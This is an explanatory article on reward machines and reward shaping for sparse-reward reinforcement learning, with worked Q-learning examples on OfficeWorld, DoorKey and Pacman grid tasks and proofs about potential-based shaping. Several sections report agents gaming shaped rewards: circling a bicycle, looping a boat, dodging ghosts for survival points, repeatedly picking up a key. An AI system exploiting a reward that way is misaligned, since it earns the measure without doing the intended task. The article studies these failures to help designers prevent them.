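# Reward machines and reward shaping in long tasks with sparse rewards: when extra reward helps and when it slows learning

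## Sparse rewards, long tasks and two grid-world tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action, and somebody has to write the code that computes it. For many tasks, the natural choice is a reward that stays at zero until the task is done. For example, a robot that must fetch a key, unlock a door and cross the next room gets 1 when it has crossed the room and 0 before then. Researchers call this a sparse reward. It is simple to write and hard to earn by doing the wrong thing, but an untrained agent that never finishes the task gets nothing to learn from.

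Designers therefore add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. They may give the agent a bonus for picking up the key or for entering places it has rarely seen. In experiments, these extra rewards have sped up learning, slowed it down, or made no difference. Researchers disagree about which outcome to expect and why, and their disagreement centers on how an agent learns from reward.

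### States, actions and Q-values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, which contains everything relevant to what can happen next. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A policy gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state.

Later rewards count for less because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. As a rule of thumb, the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it effectively considers, is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In long tasks, the choice of γ greatly affects the value of a late reward. If the only reward is a 1 that arrives with the fiftieth action, its value at the start is about 0.61 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.006 with γ = 0.9.

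The Q-value of a state and an action, written Q(s, a), is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards. An agent that knew all the true Q-values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the oldest of the algorithms that matter here, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

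Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, which is r plus γ times that maximum. The grid-world experiments in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) used α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. With these values, suppose the current estimate is 0.2, the step brings no reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 0.6. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is 0.34 above the current estimate, so the estimate rises by half that gap to 0.37. When a step ends the episode, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward.

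Q-learning reaches an optimal policy in the limit if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This guarantee does not cover how long learning takes, and almost all disputes about added rewards are about learning speed.

Q-learning agents commonly use ε-greedy exploration. With a small probability ε (0.1 in the experiments just mentioned), the agent acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. A table becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network trained on random samples from a store of past steps. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and it clips each update so that a large change to the policy brings little extra gain. Q-learning and DQN can learn from steps that another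 policy produced, whereas PPO learns from fresh batches of its own behaviour.

### Finding the reward and passing it back

A sparse reward causes two separate difficulties, and the first is exploration. Suppose a Q-learning agent's table starts at zero everywhere, and the task gives a reward of 1 only at the end. Until the agent first succeeds, every update is 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0, so the table can stay unchanged for a million steps. Meanwhile, the agent explores at random. If the task has several stages that must be completed in order, such an agent may never reach the final reward within a feasible training budget, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*.

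Suppose the agent does reach the goal once, by a route whose last 17 actions are: pick up the key, walk five steps, unlock the door, walk ten steps to the goal. Only the last action receives the reward, and its entry rises to 0.5. If the agent takes the same route again, the entry for the action before it rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. Each further repeat gives one more earlier action a nonzero entry, so the entry for picking up the key stays at zero until the seventeenth success. Working out which earlier actions led to a reward is called the credit assignment problem.

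An added signal can make credit assignment easier without helping exploration, or the reverse. With a bonus for unlocking the door, picking up the key is seven actions from a reward instead of seventeen, so its value becomes nonzero on the seventh pass. But the bonus does not help an agent that has never unlocked the door, because that agent has never received it. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places has roughly the opposite effect. It may bring the agent to the goal for the first time much sooner, but the value of the goal still has to propagate back along the route one action per pass. A bonus for picking up the key would help somewhat with both difficulties, since the key is close enough to the start for an agent to find it by wandering.

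How much credit assignment matters depends on the algorithm. PPO usually judges actions with generalized advantage estimation, which spreads the prediction error at one step back over many earlier steps, with a weight that is multiplied by γλ for each step back. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, set γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. At those values, an unexpected reward at the goal reaches an action 16 steps earlier with a weight of about 0.37 in a single update. A bonus that mainly reduces how far back reward information must travel should therefore help a PPO agent less than it helps one-step Q-learning. PPO has no comparable remedy for an agent that has not yet found the goal.

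### OfficeWorld

Much of the evidence comes from two small simulated worlds. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first, an office floor on a grid. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes its rules most exactly. Walls divide the 9 × 12 grid into rooms. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it always moves in the direction it chose unless a wall blocks it, in which case it stays put. By stepping on the right cell, it picks up coffee at either of two coffee spots, picks up mail at the mail spot, and delivers what it carries at the office. Four further cells are marked A, B, C and D. Six cells hold decorations, and stepping on one breaks it and ends the episode without reward.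 The reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

The standard tasks are to bring coffee to the office, to bring mail, to bring both in either order, and to visit A, B, C and D in sequence. The 2018 paper had all of these except the mail-only task, which the same group added in its 2020 paper. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trace one short episode of the coffee task. The agent starts at column 4, row 6, steps left onto the coffee, bumps into a wall, steps back right, and goes down twice into the office. It gets a reward of 0 for each of the first four actions and 1 for the last.

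In that episode, the agent stands on its starting cell twice. It should move left, towards the coffee, the first time and down, towards the office, the second time. Its coordinates are the same both times, so the state must also record whether it has the coffee. With that record, the coffee task has at most 108 cells × 2 stages × 4 actions = 864 Q-values, few enough for a table.

Later papers changed the rules of OfficeWorld, so a result "on OfficeWorld" may refer to any of several versions. Murari and colleagues use four tasks (coffee, coffee and mail, A then B, and A then B then C) and give less reward for slow solutions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) makes the outcome of moves partly random, subtracts 100 points for hitting a decoration, and adds a much longer task in which the agent must visit all four letters in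 order, then collect coffee and mail, then go to the office.

### DoorKey

DoorKey belongs to Minigrid, a library of grid worlds. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes these worlds as deterministic by default, with a non-zero reward only when the agent accomplishes its mission. In DoorKey, a wall with a locked door splits the grid into two rooms. The agent and the key start in one room, and the goal, a green square, is in the other. The agent has to pick up the key, unlock the door and walk to the goal.

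The official documentation, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, lists seven actions, two of which (drop and done) have no use here. The other five are turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. Because the agent has to turn to change direction, even a short walk takes more actions than in OfficeWorld. The agent also sees less, because its input is only a 7 × 7 patch of cells in front of it. Each cell is described by three numbers, for the type of object, its colour and its state (a door may be open, closed or locked). On a 16 × 16 grid, the patch covers at most 49 of 256 cells, and a key behind the agent is absent from the input.

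Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × steps/limit, where the limit is the number of steps after which the episode ends. Running out of time gives 0. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), which uses a close relative of DoorKey with the same formula, states that collecting the key and unlocking the door give no reward by themselves. The documented grid sizes are 5 × 5, 6 × 6, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16. Murari and colleagues give the limit as ten times the number of cells, which comes to 250, 360, 640 and 2,560 steps. On the 8 × 8 grid, a solution in 20 steps therefore receives about 0.97, one in 60 steps about 0.92, and one on the last step 0.1. Average return on DoorKey thus mostly measures the success rate, with a modest deduction for slower solutions.

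Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the task harder by placing two or four keys of different colours on the map, only one of which fits the door. The agent therefore has to match colours as well as find objects. Murari and colleagues allowed 5 million training steps for one key on the 8 × 8 grid, but 50 million for four keys on the same grid and 100 million for four keys on a 16 × 16 grid.

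The rules of this test also vary between papers. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) uses the 16 × 16 grid with a limit of 500 steps and a 5 per cent chance that the key drops to a neighbouring cell after the agent has picked it up. A 100-step solution gets a return of 0.82 under that limit and 0.96 under the usual one, so returns from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

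### Four kinds of added signal

Four devices for helping an agent through such tasks recur in the literature:

- A subgoal reward is a fixed bonus for completing an intermediate step, such as 0.2 for picking up the key.
- Potential-based shaping scores every state by how promising the designer thinks it is, and pays the agent for changes in the score according to a formula that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.
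- A novelty bonus is extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely seen. One common version, random network distillation, measures novelty by how badly a small network predicts the output of another, fixed one.
- A reward machine is a finite-state machine that records which stage of the task the agent has reached and determines the reward accordingly.

Unlike bonuses and shaping, a reward machine need not add any reward. In the OfficeWorld coffee task, the machine can give 0 for getting the coffee and 1 for delivering it, just as before. The agent gains a record of which stage of the task it has reached, and designers can then attach bonuses or shaping to that record.

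### Faster by what measure

Performance in these tasks is usually compared by sample efficiency, the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Papers measure it differently. For OfficeWorld, Toro Icarte and colleagues plot average reward per step during training, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1, and show the median of 60 runs. Wang and colleagues report the success rate over the last 100 training episodes. Veronese and colleagues compare curves of discounted return over five random seeds, which is a small number when runs vary widely. In an experiment on transfer between environments, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues use the area under the learning curve, which increases with both faster learning and better final performance. Both Verona papers, Veronese's and Murari's, leave the added reward out of the plotted return. This is essential because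 an agent that gathered bonuses and never finished the task would otherwise appear to be doing well.

The ranking of two methods can depend on whether performance is measured early in training or at the end. In the 2020 OfficeWorld experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a hierarchical method that learned each stage as a separate subtask was ahead early on but ended with a worse policy than the competing method. It always went to the nearest coffee, even when the other coffee made the whole trip shorter.

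The training budget has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained PPO agents with only the task's own reward for 3,000 episodes. The agents succeeded in 99.8 per cent of final episodes on the 5 × 5 DoorKey grid, but in only 2.3 per cent on the 8 × 8 grid. Yet Murari and colleagues found that plain PPO learned the 8 × 8 grid with one key quickly, within a budget of 5 million steps. Under the standard limit on episode length, 3,000 episodes are at most 1.92 million steps. The two groups also used different PPO settings, so the budget probably does not explain the whole difference. Still, an added reward that seems necessary with 3,000 episodes might turn out to be helpful but unnecessary with 5 million steps.

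The effect of extra reward on learning speed can therefore be measured in at least three ways: how soon the agent first completes the task, how many steps it needs to learn a good policy, and how much of the task's own reward it collects after training.

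## The case for rewarding subgoals

A designer who knows the steps of a task can reward some of them so that the agent gets its first reward sooner. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), for example, includes a version of DoorKey that gives a reward of 0.2 for getting the key and 0.4 for unlocking the door.

The main argument for them is that one long search costs far more than several short ones.

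### A ten-step lock

An imaginary combination lock makes the saving from subgoal rewards easy to count. To open it, an agent must choose the right one of two actions ten times in a row. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and the only reward comes with the tenth right action.

Let E(n) be the average number of steps a randomly acting agent needs to get n right actions in a row. It first has to get n − 1 in a row and then take one more step. Half the time that step is wrong and the agent has to start over. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), which simplifies to E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2. Starting from E(0) = 0, the next values are 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, and the general formula is E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. Ten right actions in a row take 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046 steps on average.

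Now add a bonus after the fifth right action, and suppose that a single success teaches the agent the first half of the combination. Finding the bonus takes 62 steps on average. After that the agent goes straight to the midpoint and guesses only from there, and these guesses also add up to 62 steps on average. But each attempt at the second half succeeds only once in 32 times, and each one begins with five steps through the half the agent already knows. That adds 32 × 5 = 160 steps. The total is 62 + 62 + 160 = 284, about a seventh of 2,046. (This assumes the agent returns to the start after first finding the bonus. If it carried straight on, it would save five steps.)

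The same calculation shows how much the position of the bonus matters:

| Position of the bonus | Average steps until the lock first opens |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,046 |
| After action 1 | 1,536 |
| After action 5 | 284 |
| After action 9 | 1,042 |

A bonus near the start or end of the lock still leaves one search almost as long as it would be without the bonus. Bonuses also save more steps on longer locks. A twenty-step lock takes 2,097,150 random steps on average, but only 1,208 with bonuses after actions 5, 10 and 15.

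Real agents only partly meet the assumptions behind these numbers. One-step Q-learning needs five successes to learn the first half, rather than the one assumed here. If its estimates start at zero and it chooses at random between actions with equal estimates, the total is roughly 320 steps, which is still a large reduction. The count also depends on the agent making no mistakes in the half it knows. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks the wrong one of two actions 5 per cent of the time, so it completes five known steps in only 77 per cent of attempts.

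The lock is also unusually harsh because one mistake erases all the agent's progress. In a ten-step corridor where a wrong action only moves the agent back one step, an agent moving at random reaches the far end in 110 steps on average, so a bonus can save far fewer steps. DoorKey and OfficeWorld lie between these extremes. A wrong turn in a room wastes a few steps, but stepping on a decoration in OfficeWorld ends the episode.

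### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, generalized the idea as the "reward horizon", which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. More precisely, a task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold in every state that the best policy visits. First, an agent that considers only the next H steps can identify the best action for the whole task, with a small chance of error. Second, the best plan for those H steps is better than the alternatives by enough, relative to the random variation in the rewards, for the agent to tell them apart in a reasonable number of tries.

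The lock's reward horizon is ten without a bonus and five with a bonus in the middle, but still nine with a bonus after action nine. Misleading bonuses do not shorten the horizon, however early they arrive, because the definition requires early rewards to point to the action that is best in the long run.

Laud and DeJong designed a simple algorithm that exploits a short horizon, H. It works forward from the starting state. In each state where it has not yet chosen an action, it tries every possible plan of H steps many times and keeps the first action of the plan with the best average result. With two actions and no randomness, there are 1,024 plans of ten steps but only 32 plans of five. They proved a bound on the number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. The bound also depends on how many states a good policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states, so a huge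 task can be easy to learn if feedback comes promptly.

The proof covers only this algorithm, which must be given H in advance. To see whether ordinary Q-learning also benefits, Laud and DeJong trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk as far as possible in episodes of about 30 actions. They varied how often the robot received a shaping reward that had worked well in their earlier research. Averaged over ten runs, the robot first walked 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with shaping at every action, 2,700 with shaping at every fifth action, 4,500 with shaping at every fifteenth, and 7,000 with no shaping.

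The order matches the theory's prediction, but longer intervals reduced the total shaping reward as well as delaying it, because the robot received the average of the shaping rewards at the end of each interval rather than the sum. The slowdown was also far from exponential. Making the interval fifteen times longer only about tripled the training time, perhaps because Q-learning can pass the value of a late reward back over repeated episodes.

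### Subgoals that pay once

The robot received its feedback at fixed intervals. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, studied bonuses for reaching particular subgoals, and asked how much they reduce the work of computing a good policy. They measured that work in rounds of value iteration, a procedure that updates every state at once:

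Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Vₖ(s′) ]

Here Vₖ(s) is the estimated value of state s after k rounds, and all values start at zero. Each round spreads information about a reward one step further from its source. With a single reward B at the goal, a state d steps away has an estimated value of zero until round d and γᵈ⁻¹B from then on. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can find the goal once the number of rounds equals the distance from the start.

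Subgoal rewards add more sources, and the information spreads from all of them at once. Zhai and colleagues first assumed that the agent can reach each subgoal at most once per episode, which they call "one-way", and that every route to the goal passes through all the subgoals in the same order. Under these assumptions, the number of rounds falls from the whole distance to the longest gap between rewards, including the gap from the start to the first subgoal. In their example, a 4 × 4 grid with walls and two subgoals, it falls from 8 to 3. The agent still takes the shortest route, because every route collects the same bonuses and a slower one only delays them.

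On the 17-action DoorKey route that begins with picking up the key, rewards for the key and the door create gaps of 1, 6 and 10 actions. Value iteration then needs 10 rounds instead of 17, because the longest gap, the walk across the second room, is 10 actions. A bonus halfway through that walk would reduce the number of rounds to 6, but a larger reward for the key would not reduce it at all.

Value iteration needs a complete model of the task, including states the agent has never visited, so the theorem covers credit assignment but not exploration. For the ten-step lock, a bonus in the middle cuts the number of rounds of value iteration from ten to five, while it reduces the random search to a seventh.

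Zhai and colleagues also tested learning from experience, in mazes they built in Minigrid. In the Single-Path Maze, a 7 × 7 grid, the goal pays 10 and each of several marked cells along the only route pays 1 the first time the agent arrives. The 3-Door maze is a 9 × 9 grid in which three routes lead to the goal, each blocked by locked doors with keys of matching colours. The goal again pays 10, and each key or door pays 2. The researchers trained 100 separate Q-learning agents in each condition and tested each agent once. The table gives the number that reached the goal:

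| Maze | Training episodes | Goal reward only | With subgoal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Path | 18 | 6 | 59 |
| Single-Path | 36 | 10 | 100 |
| 3-Door | 40 | 3 | 90 |
| 3-Door | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| 3-Door | 160 | 74 | 100 |

These effects are large and, with 100 independent training runs per condition, unlikely to be due to chance. The exploration rate was 0.8, so most of the agents' actions during training were random regardless of reward. The bonuses could therefore have steered exploration only a little, which suggests that most of the gain came from faster credit assignment.

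DQN, PPO and A2C, an older relative of PPO, also learned faster with subgoal rewards in both mazes. For these algorithms, the 100 tests came from only ten trained networks, each tested ten times. The PPO agents used a discount factor of 0.9, so one update weighted an unexpected reward by about 0.08 for an action taken 16 steps earlier, compared with 0.37 at γ = 0.99. PPO therefore had more to gain from closer rewards than it would with the higher discount factor common on DoorKey.

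The 3-Door maze contains the same kinds of objects as DoorKey, but the agent sees the whole grid instead of a 7 × 7 patch, so it does not have to search for a key outside its view. The results are therefore good evidence that rewards for keys and doors help an agent learn what to do with them, but weaker evidence that these rewards help it find a hidden key in a large room.

### Several routes to the goal

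When there is more than one route, subgoal rewards can change which one the agent should take. Suppose an OfficeWorld agent can get coffee in 2 steps and deliver it at step 12, or get coffee from another machine in 5 steps and deliver it at step 8. Delivery earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. With no bonus, the two routes are worth 0.31 and 0.48 at the start, so the agent should take the quicker one. A bonus of 0.2 for getting coffee changes these values to 0.49 and 0.61, which still favors the quicker route. A bonus of 1 changes them to 1.21 and 1.13, so the agent should now get the nearer coffee, even though delivery takes longer. The slower route becomes the better one when the bonus exceeds about 0.67.

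Zhai and colleagues call this the multi-path setting and consider it more typical of practical tasks than the single-path one. They proved that, under certain conditions, the agent goes to the nearest subgoal it can reach directly, then to the next nearest, until it can reach the goal without passing another subgoal. Learning this takes only as many rounds of value iteration as the greatest distance to the nearest subgoal at any point in the task, but the agent may miss the shortest route. A second theorem gives conditions under which the agent goes straight to the goal once it is in reach. The goal must be close enough compared with the nearest subgoal, though a larger goal reward generally allows it to be farther away.

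The nearest-subgoal result is guaranteed only under narrow conditions on the discount factor γ, the smallest distance h between subgoals, and the ratio of the goal reward to a subgoal reward. If γ + γʰ is at most 1, the ratio must be below 1/(1 − γʰ). If γ + γʰ is greater than 1, the ratio must lie between 1/(1 − γʰ) and (1 − γ)/γ¹⁺ʰ, which is impossible because the lower limit is always above the upper limit. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee therefore requires subgoals at least 22 steps apart and a goal reward at most about 1.1 times the subgoal reward. If the subgoals are closer together, skipping the nearest one for a cluster further away can give a higher return.

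The mazes in the experiments fall well outside this range. Zhai and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that agents succeed under broader ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for the multi-path setting.

They tested the choice of route in another 9 × 9 grid, the 4-Door maze. Its shortest route takes 12 steps and passes the fewest doors, while the longest has at least three doors to unlock. Each key and door gave a reward of 2, and the goal gave 10 in one condition and 1,000 in the other. After 150 episodes of Q-learning, 99 of 100 agents reached the goal when its reward was 10, and all 100 did when it was 1,000, with average routes of 25 and 23 steps. After 3,150 episodes, all the agents with the smaller goal reward took 24 steps and collected 12 points from keys and doors, while those with the larger goal reward averaged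 12.2 steps and 4.5 points.

Discounting explains the difference. With γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 10 has a value of 3.1 at the start if it arrives at step 12, and 0.9 if it arrives at step 24. The longer route loses 2.3 points, which the rewards for extra keys and doors can make up. If the goal reward is 1,000, the loss is about 225 points, far more than all the subgoal rewards together.

In this maze, a larger goal reward led to the shortest route without delaying the first successes. The agent learned that route slowly, however. It still averaged 19 steps after 750 episodes and reached an average of 13 only after 1,550. A detour of 12 steps may be acceptable if the designer mainly wants the agent to succeed. If the length of the route matters, the designer needs to keep the bonuses small relative to the goal reward or remove them later in training.

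### Rewards the agent can collect again and again

The same paper contains a small Pacman experiment in which one added reward helped and another did great harm. Pacman has to eat all the food pellets while a ghost chases it by the shortest path. Winning pays 10 and losing costs 10. Zhai and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with different rewards for eating a pellet and for surviving a move, and measured win rates over 1,000 test games per entry:

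| Reward per pellet | Reward per move survived | 100 episodes | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 7.7% | 12.9% |

The food rewards mainly made learning faster. With 10 points per pellet, the agents won 93.6 per cent of games after 1,000 episodes, a level that agents without added rewards reached after about 2,000. By 2,500 episodes, the difference in win rate had shrunk to about two percentage points. Eating a pellet is a one-way subgoal, because the pellet is gone once Pacman has eaten it. Pacman must eat every pellet to win, so the food rewards reinforce necessary steps before the game is won.

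The last row differs from the second only by adding a point for each move survived, and the final win rate drops from 98.4 to 12.9 per cent. Pacman can collect this reward on every move without making progress towards winning. At a discount factor of 0.9, one point per move for ever is worth 10, as much as a win. The agents concentrated on dodging the ghost, neglected the food, and usually got caught eventually.

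Zhai and colleagues constructed a case in which the agent gets permanently stuck at a subgoal. The goal gives a reward of 10 and a repeatable subgoal gives 100, with γ = 0.9. By walking into a wall, the agent can stay on the subgoal and collect another 100 with every action, for a discounted total of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. More computation does not help, because staying there is the best policy under these rewards. A much smaller bonus would have the same effect. If the goal is one step away, staying is better whenever the bonus exceeds (1 − γ) times the goal reward, which is 1 here and 0.1 with γ = 0.99.

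The ten-step lock can have the same problem. Suppose opening it earns a reward of 1, the bonus in the middle is 0.5, and a wrong action returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. The agent can then take five right actions, collect the bonus, make a deliberate mistake and start again. With γ = 0.99, repeating this loop gives a discounted return of about 8.2, compared with about 1.4 for opening the lock. The estimate of 284 steps therefore also depends on the agent being able to collect the bonus only once per episode, or on a mistake ending the episode.

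In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because on each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

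Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small numerical example of the problem. Every ordinary step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point each time. Without discounting, an agent that does this for long enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal. DeepMind (2020) describes a similar failure in a boat-racing game, where an agent with a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track went in circles instead of finishing the race.

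Penalizing the agent for moving backwards removes the gain from such loops. The DoorKey version with rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 also adds 0.01 for each cell the agent moves closer to the next subgoal and deducts 0.01 for each cell it moves away, so a step forward and a step back cancel out. Potential-based shaping generalizes this rule. Zhai and colleagues suggest a cruder remedy of keeping repeatable rewards small. They cite the rewards OpenAI used to train agents for the video game Dota 2. Winning earned 5 and destroying a tower, which can happen only once per tower, earned between 2.25 and 4.5, but gaining gold or experience earned only 0.006 or 0.002.

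Whether a subgoal is one-way can depend on small details of the rules. An unlocked door in the 3-Door maze never locks again, so a reward for unlocking it is safe. A reward for opening a door would be repeatable if the agent could close and reopen it. In the version of DoorKey where the key sometimes drops to a neighbouring cell, the agent can pick up the same key several times. The designer has to reward only the first pickup and include in the agent's observations whether it has already received that reward. Otherwise, picking up the key sometimes earns the reward and sometimes doesn't in states the agent can't tell apart, and the Q-value of that action becomes an average of the two cases.

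Subgoal rewards should speed up learning under certain conditions. The agent must be able to find the first subgoal by wandering, and then find each later subgoal, and the goal itself, without too long a search. The subgoals must lie on the way to the goal, each must be rewarded only once per episode, and the agent must be able to tell which ones it has already reached. If good solutions pass through different subgoals, the bonuses must also be small enough that the best route still earns the highest return. The standard DoorKey task meets most of these conditions, since every solution picks up the key and then unlocks the door. The first condition is the most doubtful, because on a 16 × 16 grid the agent may wander for a long time before it sees the key.

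## The case for potential-based shaping

Advocates of potential-based shaping hold that added reward may change how fast an agent learns but should never change which behaviour is best. They want a rule that ensures this even if the agent can collect the added reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed such a rule. The designer assigns each state s a potential, Φ(s), which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the task's own:

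F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a clearly higher potential earns extra reward, and moving back costs about as much.

### A key the agent can drop

Suppose a designer rewards every pick-up of the key in DoorKey with 0.3, reaching the goal earns 1, and γ = 0.99. An agent that keeps picking up the key and dropping it collects 0.3 on every second step, for a discounted total of

0.3 + 0.3 × 0.99² + 0.3 × 0.99⁴ + … = 0.3/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 15.1

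Reaching the goal is worth at most 1, so the best policy under these rewards never opens the door. A time limit barely matters, because an episode on the 8 × 8 grid lasts 640 steps, which is enough to collect 15.05. Shrinking the bonus helps only below about 0.02, the size at which endless pick-ups are worth as much as the goal.

With a potential of 0.3 in every state where the agent holds the key and 0 in every other state, instead of the bonus, picking up the key gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.297. Dropping it gives 0.99 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The loss comes one step later, so discounted to the time of the pick-up, it is 0.99 × (−0.3) = −0.297. The gain and loss cancel, however often the agent picks up and drops the key.

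The cancellation depends on the factor γ in the formula. Without it, the agent would gain 0.3 and then lose 0.3 one step later, for a discounted net gain of 0.003 per round, or about 0.15 in total if the agent repeats this forever. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Shaping*, notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out anyway.

Bonuses for getting closer to the goal can have the same fault. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents on two 9 × 9 Minigrid tasks in which the agent has to find the only gap in a line of walls or lava. One bonus rewarded any reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal and deducted nothing for moving away. An agent can therefore collect it repeatedly by going back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Each round trip takes six actions, including turns, and repeating it forever is worth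 about 2.0, again more than reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned its task, but 17 of 20 did when the bonus used the same distances as a potential.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent receives three shaping rewards, which discounting multiplies by 1, γ and γ²:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
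γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

In the sum of these lines, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the first and last potentials remain. After N steps the total is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the episode goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero to remove that term. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. They change every policy's return by the same amount, so the policies keep their order, and one that was 0.05 worse than the best is still 0.05 worse. A nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is therefore also nearly optimal for the original task.

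The same result follows from Q-values, and Klassen's slides go through this version of the proof. The optimal Q-values of the original task satisfy the Bellman equation, where E is the average over possible next states:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

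This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task must be Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the formula is necessary, in the limited sense that any added reward without this form makes a suboptimal policy look optimal in at least one task. Without discounting, for example, if an added reward is not a difference of potentials, the agent can collect different totals of it on two routes between the same pair of states. If one route gives 0.3 more added reward and the task's own rewards favour the other by 0.1, the agent will prefer the wrong route.

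Bonuses that are not potential-based can also be harmless. A one-time reward for a subgoal that lies on every route, as in the single-path mazes of Zhai and colleagues, leaves the shortest route best. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment allows harmless added rewards that are not potential-based. A designer has to know something about the environment to recognise these rewards, but can use potential-based shaping safely without that knowledge.

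### Where an episode stops

The original theorem covered tasks that go on for ever or end in a single absorbing state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping can change the best policy when episodes can end in different states. The term γᴺΦ(s_N), left over when the shaping rewards are summed, depends on where the agent finishes.

In Grześ's example, the agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and chooses between two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the total reward is 990 for entering the first goal and 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for entering the second, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward of its own. It makes the same mistake for any γ above about 0.1.

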